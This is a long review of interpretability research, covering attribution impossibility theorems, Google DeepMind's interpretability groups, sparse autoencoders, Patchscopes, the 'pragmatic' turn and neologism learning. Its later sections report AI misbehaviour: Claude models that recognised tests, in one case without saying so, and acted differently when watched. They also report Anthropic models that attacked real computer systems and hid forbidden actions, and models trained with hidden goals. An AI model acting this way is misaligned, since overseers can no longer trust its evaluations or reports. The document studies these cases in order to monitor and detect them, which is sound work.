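These experiments are the main reason to take the theorem seriously in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* concedes that structure in trained models might have helped the attribution methods, since training does not produce arbitrary functions. On these tasks it helped only a little. However, the experiments do not cover every task, and a different neighbourhood size could change the scores.

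### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model directly. In the one-feature example, two evaluations can distinguish model A from model B. At x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, model A outputs 0.9 and 1.1, while model B outputs 1.1 and 0.9. Integrated gradients cannot distinguish the two models, even with many more evaluations. The researchers proved that repeated evaluation of this kind can outperform SHAP and integrated gradients.

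The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features a question involves at once, because the features can change in combination. The paper's figures come to about 20,000 evaluations for ten features. If each feature could take only a high and a low value, ten features would have 1,024 combinations and 30 would have more than a billion. A photograph has far too many features for this to be feasible.

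In practice, users have to narrow the question to a specific feature. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can add it to other photographs and compare the predictions. Adebayo and colleagues checked their X-ray networks for hospital tags in this way. But someone has to suspect the tag first. People often use saliency maps because they do not yet know what to ask, and querying cannot replace that exploration. A map could still suggest a feature to test, as long as users rely on the test for the answer.

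### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result, like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about feature visualization. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show more precisely when a model's structure helps. For a smooth model, any complete and linear method that gives zero to irrelevant features equals

gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder.

For a linear model, the remainder is zero, so the attribution has the right sign for any feature above its baseline value. For 3x − 2x² at x = 1, the first term is −1 and the remainder is 2, so the total has the wrong sign. If a method's attributions cannot change much when the model's outputs change slightly, the remainder is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature times the number of features. Attributions are therefore more trustworthy for a nearly linear model with a dozen features than for an image classifier. Because every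 method that satisfies the axioms is close to gradient times input, Taimeskhanov and Garreau think these methods may share its faults, such as maps that resemble the output of an edge detector.

Another objection is that attribution was never meant to predict the effect of small changes. A bank may want to know why an applicant's score differs from that of a typical applicant, and completeness is designed to divide exactly that difference among the applicant's features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* likewise classifies methods by the questions they are used to answer, including what the input is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent.

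The objection is fair, but it requires people to say which question an attribution answers, and they rarely do. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare attributions to statistics such as the p-value, which has a precise meaning that even scientists often get wrong. They point out that attribution methods are all presented as measuring feature importance, yet give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. One misreading they list is that a feature with zero attribution is irrelevant.

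*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero and irrelevant features have nonzero scores. This can happen in a model with two binary features.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and it stays at 1 for any x₂ unless x₁ changes. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 1.5. Learning x₁ first moves the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and learning it second moves it from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x₁ gets a score of 0, while x₂ gets −0.5. An auditor using these scores to look for a forbidden feature would clear x₁, even though it determines the output.

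In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) note that even a correct answer to the recourse question is limited, because a change that improves the model's output need not improve the real outcome. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the reading, so age affects its output although it has no connection with the disease. Treating a symptom can also lower a predicted risk without affecting the underlying condition. Haufe and colleagues agree that researchers should state the problem before designing the method.

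*Matryoshka attribution*, a 2026 method from Stanford, applies that advice to the internal parts of language models. The user defines a loss, such as how far the model's answer changes. At each training step, the program picks a random number k, largely preserves the k parts with the highest scores and moves the others toward their activations for a different input. It then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The method ranks the parts by importance rather than assigning them contributions that add up to a total, so the theorem does not apply. It leads a public benchmark for locating circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. Avoiding the theorem does not by itself guarantee a good ranking, but the benchmark tests the ranking on the task for which the program learned it.

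### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Querying a model settles a question about that model. A different difficulty appears when someone trains it again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied rankings of features by their overall importance when some features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other. They proved that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

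- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are so strongly correlated that a lender's model can predict about equally well by relying mainly on either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

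The argument's only assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, is that training can produce both kinds of model. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, as part of a collection of 305 theorems and lemmas. Translating the work into Lean also exposed two inconsistencies in their original assumptions.

| | Bilodeau and colleagues | Caraker and colleagues |
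|---|---|---|
| Models | One trained model | All the models that retraining could produce |
| Question | How does the output change near one input? | Which feature matters more overall? |
| Source of the problem | The attribution depends on the whole change from the baseline | Correlated features can replace each other |
| Remedy | Evaluate the model near the input | Average over many models and accept ties |

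Neither remedy solves the other problem. Averaging the attributions of models shaped like B would still give 1, and querying one lender's model many times would not show what the next training run will produce.

The theorem is simple, so its importance depends on how often rankings change in practice. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They consider this an underestimate because the survey had limited statistical power. In a breast cancer dataset, the order of a pair of correlated features flipped 48% of the time.

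Caraker and colleagues' predictions about the size of the effect are less reliable. In gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one after another, the first feature chosen absorbs most of the signal it shares with a correlated feature. Their formula predicts that at a correlation of 0.9, the model will use the first feature 5.3 times as often as the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from its assumptions, but not that real models satisfy them, and Caraker and colleagues describe such figures as order-of-magnitude predictions.

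Their remedy, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages the SHAP values. Ranking two features takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the true average difference between their importances and σ is how much the difference varies from model to model. If Δ is a third of σ, this comes to 25 models. If the features are interchangeable, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so DASH reports a tie. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. An applicant refused by one model may still need to know what that model did, which requires the lender to examine that model.

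## The merger and the two groups in Google DeepMind, 2023–2026

The merger of Brain and DeepMind put Been Kim's group in the same unit as DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which was trying to reverse-engineer language models. By the end of 2025 the two groups' preferred methods had become more similar, though the merger was probably not the reason.

### What Google merged

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and DeepMind, wrote that combining the Brain team with DeepMind would "significantly accelerate" Google's progress in AI. The first big joint project was a series of multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. In a separate note on the Google DeepMind site, Hassabis told his staff that they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. Neither note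 mentions interpretability. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind its competitors.

Hassabis led the new unit. Jeff Dean, a founder of Brain, became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, the division that Brain had left. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Brain, joined the research leadership under DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who also headed a new scientific board with members from Brain and DeepMind.

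Google Research kept its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google Research's responsible AI teams would also move to Google DeepMind, to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had already moved to Google's central Trust and Safety team. In 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the leadership was changing again. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind, Hassabis became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Dean left to start a new organisation.

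### Where the interpretability researchers went

Kim's group moved into Google DeepMind with Brain. One visiting researcher's thesis calls the group the Deep Understanding team. Its members included Robert Geirhos, who worked with Kim on *Don't trust your eyes*, and for a time John Hewitt, who later joined Columbia University.

Nanda joined DeepMind's language model interpretability team in 2023 and later became its leader. The team is part of the company's AGI safety and alignment group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Tom McGrath, who led the first AlphaZero study, left for Goodfire, the company where Cammarata wrote his essay on neurons.

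The position of PAIR, the People + AI Research initiative, is less clear. Pichai did not name it among the teams that moved in 2024. Some of its members were still publishing from Google Research in January 2024, so the merger did not immediately bring all of Google's interpretability researchers together.

### A circuit in Chinchilla

The DeepMind team's first large study after the merger tested whether circuits research works on a big language model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 10,000 times as many as GoogLeNet. They investigated how it answers multiple-choice questions. After retrieving the answer "Paris", for example, the model still has to match it to option C.

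The researchers looked for the parts of the model that made the correct letter more likely. They measured how much each part added to the letter's logit, then checked its effect by replacing its activations with those from another question, a method similar to causal tracing. Only a small set of parts had much effect. Some were attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. At the end of the question, the "correct letter" heads attended to the letter of the right option and copied it into the answer.

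An attention head weights earlier positions in the text by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress these vectors into a much smaller space without making the head worse at ordinary multiple-choice questions. The compressed vectors seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, list position explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

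The methods for finding important parts worked on a model of this size, but explaining what those parts represent was much harder. The task was also simple, because the researchers studied only how the model picks the letter, not how it knows the answer. The study appeared three months after the merger, too soon for the merger to have influenced it much.

### Gemma Scope

In 2024 the team turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training SAEs for every layer of a model is expensive for researchers outside large companies, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs containing over 30 million learned directions in total. The set covers every layer of the two smaller models in Google's freely available Gemma 2 family and some layers of the largest.

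These SAEs use the JumpReLU function, which outputs zero up to a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.6 becomes 0 and an input of 1.5 stays at 1.5. The 0.6 may be just interference from other features. An ordinary ReLU could also remove it if the SAE first subtracted 1 from every input, but this would reduce 1.5 to 0.5 and understate how strongly the feature is present.

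In December 2025, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders as well as SAEs for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. By then, the team had stopped treating SAEs as a research priority.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The change followed an experiment that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They trained classifiers on the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights to detect harmful requests. They then tested the classifiers on new requests of the same kind and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

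An ordinary linear probe can weight every activation in a layer, while an SAE probe uses only a few of the SAE's coefficients, each of which should correspond to something a person can understand. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on jailbreaks, because a classifier built from meaningful parts should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data.

| Classifier | Training data | New requests of the same kind | Jailbreaks |
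|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE coefficient | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| About 20 SAE coefficients | Good | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The SAEs may have seen too few conversations, since most of their training text was not chat. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations, with no limit on the number of SAE features it could use. This probe did worse on jailbreaks than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

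This was one task on one model, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, had compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets. They tried conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found that SAE probes had no consistent advantage.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, reported a similar result for steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It tested many methods on Gemma 2 models, including the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each method had to recognize text that contained a concept (detection) and make the model include the concept in its answers (steering). Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the answer's score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.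 An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, but a 0 on any rating makes the score 0, so a method gains nothing by repeating a concept until the text becomes nonsense.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE direction | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | – | 0.89 |

The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best detector is in effect a concept activation vector, calculated with the simple method that Aslam and colleagues later found more stable for TCAV, but it steered the model much less effectively than a prompt did.

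The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs. The other vectors came from labelled examples, while the researchers chose each SAE direction by its written description. Using the labelled examples to choose the direction improved detection a great deal. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that choosing directions by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. SAEs therefore contain useful directions, but finding the right one may take the same labelled data that a simpler method could use directly.

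### Patchscopes

While DeepMind's team was training SAEs, another group at Google was getting language models to describe their own activations in words. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Patchscopes*. Asma Ghandeharioun had worked with Kim on editing facts in language models, and her coauthors Adam Pearce and Lucas Dixon were members of PAIR. *Patchscopes* lists its Google authors under Google Research, so it did not come from the merged unit.

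A Patchscope moves an activation vector from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a source text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and record the vector h at one layer and position.
2. Write a target prompt that asks for the information of interest. To get a description, the prompt might list several names with a short description of each, and end with a placeholder, "x".
3. Run a model on the target prompt, but at a chosen layer replace the placeholder's vector with f(h).
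4. Let the model continue the text, and read the result as a description of h.

The function f usually leaves the vector unchanged. If the two models differ, f can be a learned mapping from the first model's activation space to the second's, so that a larger model can describe the activations of a smaller one.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this to study how a model identifies the person a name refers to. Given the vector for "Wales" from the first layers, the model described a country. Given the vector from a few layers later, it described a royal title, and from later layers still, Diana. The model had gradually combined the last word with the words before it. A linear probe could show this only if someone had thought of the three possibilities in advance and collected examples of each.

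Many older methods are special cases of Patchscopes. The logit lens, for example, applies a model's last step to an earlier layer's activations to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. In Patchscope terms, it moves the activation vector straight to the last layer. This works poorly for early layers, whose activations are arranged differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead moved the vector into a prompt that repeats words ("cat → cat; hello → hello"), which gives the model more layers to process it. From about the tenth layer on, this recovered the model's final prediction more accurately than the logit lens did.

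They also extracted facts, such as a country's currency, from the vector for the country's name. On six of 12 such tasks, a Patchscope was significantly more accurate than a linear probe, although only the probe had training examples.

In the last experiment, the researchers used the method to correct errors. A model may know which company created Visual Basic and who runs Microsoft, yet fail to name the chief executive of the company that created Visual Basic. The researchers moved the vector for the inner phrase, "the company that created Visual Basic", to the place where the model needed the company's name. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 50%. They had to know how each question divided into steps, so the result is more useful as evidence of where the reasoning fails than as a practical way to fix it.

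The weakness of a Patchscope is that the second run also draws on information in the model's weights. If the description mentions that Diana married Prince Charles, that fact may have been in the vector, or the vector may have encoded only her name and the second run added the marriage. Fluent descriptions are also easy to believe, a problem Lipton had raised about explanations designed to satisfy people.

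### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team announced that completely reverse-engineering neural networks was no longer its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) said they would instead work directly on problems that matter for making AGI safe, and asked other researchers to do the same.

One reason was that the team was disappointed with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 improving them, and had measured progress by how accurately an SAE reproduced the activations for a given number of active directions. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful. Nanda and colleagues thought they had learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and that they should have done so earlier.

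They also saw obstacles to fully explaining any large model. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Most existing methods explain a single run of the network, but recent models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so one answer can depend on thousands of runs, each with some randomness.

The other reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Nanda and colleagues gave an example from Anthropic. In the company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers there subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic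 Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda described the case as an important influence on his thinking.

Kim and colleagues had suggested this kind of edit in the 2017 draft of TCAV.

The team's new procedure starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently when they are being tested. The researchers then choose a "proxy task", which they can measure on a current model and which should show progress toward the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that can confirm what they found.

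Nanda and colleagues still recommend SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it. This division is much like the one between circuits research and concept methods. The team also accepted that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and called it "one bet among several".

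### Critics of the pragmatic approach

A critic objects in *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that pragmatic interpretability will favor projects that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Work on a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and under this approach it has to outperform less demanding methods that ignore the internals. The critic thinks researchers should commit to either understanding or better scores, because those who pursue both will in practice end up prioritizing scores.

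Nanda and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They argued that a proxy task can measure understanding, and cited an experiment in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. They also warned that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that openly admit to lying. But the objection still applies to much of what the team recommends. A linear probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly without revealing how the model recognizes harm. The team itself said that its new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense.

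A second objection is that researchers who must explain beforehand how a project will be useful may avoid basic questions, which can lead to discoveries that nobody can plan. Two weeks is also very little time to study such a question. Olah and colleagues' work on GoogLeNet took thousands of hours and had no proxy task to aim at. It also led to the theory of superposition, and so to years of work on SAEs, but researchers now regard some of that work as misdirected. A proxy task might have revealed the problem sooner.

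Cammarata instead thinks that researchers turned to SAEs because they wrongly believed neurons were too tangled to interpret, and that the disappointing results are little evidence against studying the neurons themselves. If he is right, the team gave up on reverse-engineering after testing one of the less promising ways to do it. His evidence appeared ten months after the team's announcement. It mostly concerns single neurons, so it does not resolve the difficulties with long reasoning or with parts that compensate for each other.

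### Anthropic's similar change

Anthropic, the main centre of ambitious reverse-engineering since Olah helped found it, made a similar change a year after Nanda's team. For years, its interpretability team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

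Lindsey gives more urgent reasons than Nanda's team did. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may no longer reveal what they are doing. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough as the main defence.

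One of these tools resembles a Patchscope but adds a check on the description it produces. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Adam Pearce, a Patchscopes researcher who had moved to Anthropic, was a co-author.

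In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being true or readable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the first model can invent thoughts, and that nobody can trace a description back to the part of the vector that caused it.

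### Did the merger bring the groups together?

The published work of the two groups overlapped very little. The table lists their main projects after the merger.

| Year | Nanda's team | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Circuits in Chinchilla | *Don't trust your eyes*; *Does Localization Inform Editing?*; first version of the grandmaster study |
| 2024 | Gemma Scope | Journal version of the impossibility theorems |
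| 2025 | SAEs compared with probes; the pragmatic turn; Gemma Scope 2 | Teaching models new words for concepts; journal version of the grandmaster study |

Kim's publication list up to December 2025 includes one paper with Nanda, a 2025 proposal for models that help people understand them through conversation. She is not among the eight authors of the pragmatic announcement. An outside survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists both under "pragmatic interpretability", but this is weak evidence that they work together, because the same list includes Dario Amodei and the philosopher David Chalmers.

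The two groups' ideas became more alike. Nanda's team came to prefer finding directions from labelled examples, as Kim's group had always done. It also adopted a rule close to the one Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, that researchers should test a method on a task connected to its intended use.

Other factors explain the move away from SAEs better than the merger does. The evidence against SAEs came partly from Stanford and MIT, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that people in universities and in AI safety had reached similar conclusions before them. Anthropic moved in the same direction without a merger. Brain and DeepMind researchers could also work together without one, as they had on AlphaZero in 2021. The merger may have made the joint paper easier to arrange, but no public document confirms this.

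The groups still differ in what they want from an explanation. Nanda's team considers a probe that reliably catches harmful requests a success even if nobody learns anything from it. Kim's group wants people to learn from the model, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's moves.

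## Interpretability as communication, 2022–2026

Kim described this aim a year before the merger in *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. In the abstract, she described the goal as a language that would let people learn from AI and be inspired by it. She expected this language to be imperfect but useful. She and her colleagues later developed a method for teaching language models new words. They also proposed that models should help people understand them through conversation.

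### Two sets of concepts

Kim pictured two overlapping regions, H for what humans can represent and M for what machines can. Some concepts lie in both, some only in H and some only in M. A shared language should increase the overlap.

Kim's example of something only in M came from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol surprised expert commentators and helped it win. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she wanted people to be able to ask such a system why it chose a move.

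AlphaGo searched through lines of play, so it may have found the surprising move largely by calculation rather than through an unfamiliar concept. Kim and two colleagues later wrote only that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" that motivated the move, and that nobody yet understood what it was.

Kim thought people would need different languages for different tasks, such as construction and writing. Each should reflect the nature of the machine and expand what people know. TCAV can contribute, but only with concepts a person has already thought of.

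She also described an experiment on imperfect explanations in which participants played cooks in a computer game and received advice from a machine, some of it unreliable. Unreliable advice still helped when it mentioned a goal, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce, but errors did more damage when it didn't. This supports her view that an imperfect language can be useful, although following cooking instructions is much easier than understanding a new concept.

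### The case for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that people need new words, or neologisms, for the machine concepts they want to learn and the human concepts they want to teach machines.

One problem is that people and machines have different concepts. Even where their concepts seem to overlap, a model's idea of good code may differ from a programmer's. Another is choosing a level of abstraction. A network's complete calculation is exact, but reading it does not produce understanding. A statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is readable but too vague to predict much. A third is confirmation bias, because researchers like to find human concepts in networks. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of film reviews and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would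 remind people that what the neuron tracks may differ from sentiment in ways they have not noticed.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that new words help with all three. A word stays in use only if it is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, as "doomscrolling" is. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A new label is weak protection against bias, though. One of the researchers' own words is written as "good" with a superscript m, and a reader can easily forget the superscript.

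They also answered four opposing views. One is that larger models will come to share human concepts without special effort. They replied that models still make mistakes no person would make, and that the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people. This is plausible, but a machine can surpass people without using unfamiliar concepts, as a calculator does at arithmetic. The chess study provides some evidence of unfamiliar concepts, but from only four players.

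Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accepted that people may be able to describe any new concept with a longer phrase made of existing words, but they considered this impractical, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a weaker claim than the one in their title, that people can't understand AI with existing words.

An experiment with existing words supports the weaker claim. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave language models three examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ, and asked them to complete another. Adding the name "XOR" improved accuracy much more than adding a definition did. Neither helped with XNOR, the opposite operation, whose name is much rarer in text. A word that a model has seen often can therefore help it more than a definition.

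Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disputed a third view, that a complete map of a model's circuits would explain everything. They argued that the approach does not scale, and that biologists have mapped all the connections in a small worm's nervous system without fully understanding the worm. The comparison is imperfect because a wiring diagram does not directly show how strongly each connection acts. Researchers know every weight in a neural network, and the proposed map would also include each feature's function. The objection about scale is stronger, since nobody has produced such a map for a large model.

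The last view is that the best explanation is exact and uses as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked whether exactness means describing layers, neurons, computer code or the atoms in the chip. But few circuits researchers hold the extreme version of this view, since they already use abstractions such as "curve detector". A better argument against the view is that researchers choose the parts of a circuit without considering what a person is ready to learn. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want new words for concepts just beyond a person's current understanding.

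### How to teach a model a new word

Neologism embedding learning adds one new word to a language model and trains only its embedding, the vector that represents it:

1. Add the word w to the vocabulary and copy an existing word's embedding as its starting point.
2. Write prompts, x, that use w in ordinary sentences.
3. For each prompt, collect a chosen response, y_c, that fits the intended meaning and a rejected response, y_r, that does not.
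4. Freeze all the model's other weights and adjust w's embedding by gradient descent until the model favours the chosen responses.

If a user never types the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

For one pair of responses, let r_c be the logarithm of the chosen response's current probability divided by its probability before training, and let r_r be the same quantity for the rejected response. The program minimizes the average of

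L = −log σ(β(r_c − r_r)) − log σ(βr_c),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.2. The first term rewards a wider gap between the responses, and the second rewards making the chosen one more likely.

| Situation | r_c | r_r | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 5 | −5 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Both fall, rejected by more | −5 | −15 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 1.44 |

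The first term alone gives the last two rows the same value. In early experiments without the second term, both responses became less likely and the model's text deteriorated.

### Length, diversity and "good"

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tested three new words on a small Gemma model with about 2 billion weights. The first word controlled length and replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Only the chosen responses in the preference data met the length requirement. On the test questions, Gemma never wrote enough without the new word, but many of its responses with the word were the right length.

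The researchers measured only length, and one of their examples shows why quality matters too. Ordinary Gemma's recipe for tiramisu was 344 words too short. The recipe written with the new word was long enough, but it listed ladyfingers as an ingredient and never used them.

The second word was meant to elicit varied answers. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote several different answers to each question, and the training data ranked each new answer above the previous one. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten tries. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word raised this substantially. The researchers called the experiment a toy example, and they did not compare the word with simpler remedies, such as making the model's sampling more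 random.

The third word was meant to teach people something about the model. Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 prompts and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated responses, so that it would stand for what Gemma rates as a good answer. With the new word in place of "good", Gemma's average rating was 3.8 when they asked for "extremely good" responses and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones.

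The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most responses a 4. Gemma refused the "not good" request for a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses. It had not seen "not" with the new word in training, so this is some evidence that the word combines with ordinary language. But both scores come from requests that used the new word, so they do not show whether plain "good" would have worked as well.

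### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven simple concepts with a larger model, Gemma 3 4B. They had another model write answers to 700 questions under instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". They then trained each word on requests for "a … answer", with the word in the gap, and tested it on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap it closes:

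(result with the word − ordinary result) / (training data − ordinary result).

For short answers, ordinary Gemma averaged 787 words and the training data averaged 90. An average of 90 words would score 100%, and an average of about 55 would score 105%.

The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, though it had never seen a definition. They call this self-verbalization. They asked for synonyms and gave Gemma a 12-question survey, starting its replies for it with phrases such as "these responses are characterized by". Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned the survey answers into one instruction.

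Such descriptions could be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues tested them with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a prompt with its synonym or description and checked whether the behaviour still appeared.

| Concept | New word | Description from survey | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
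| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, which is impressive but weakens the case for needing them. The training data came from English instructions, so it is not surprising that English could describe these concepts.

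A high score also does not prove that a description is accurate. The training data for "wrong answers" contained factual errors, but the description called for random words or strings of characters. It scored 127% because such replies are even less correct than factual errors. Gemma's survey answers were also inconsistent, describing the same word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" in one place and as friendly and helpful in another.

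The survey also asked Gemma to answer in the style of the new word, so its replies sometimes displayed the behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected Gemma's frequent use of "like" and included it in the instruction. If so, the description drew on Gemma's observed behaviour as well as its account of itself.

### Words that only models understand

The most surprising result came from the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's output described it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. Hewitt recalls in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that the researchers first took this for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median length fell from 37 sentences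 to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they have similar effects on models. But asking for "a record answer", another of Gemma's synonyms, did not shorten the responses.

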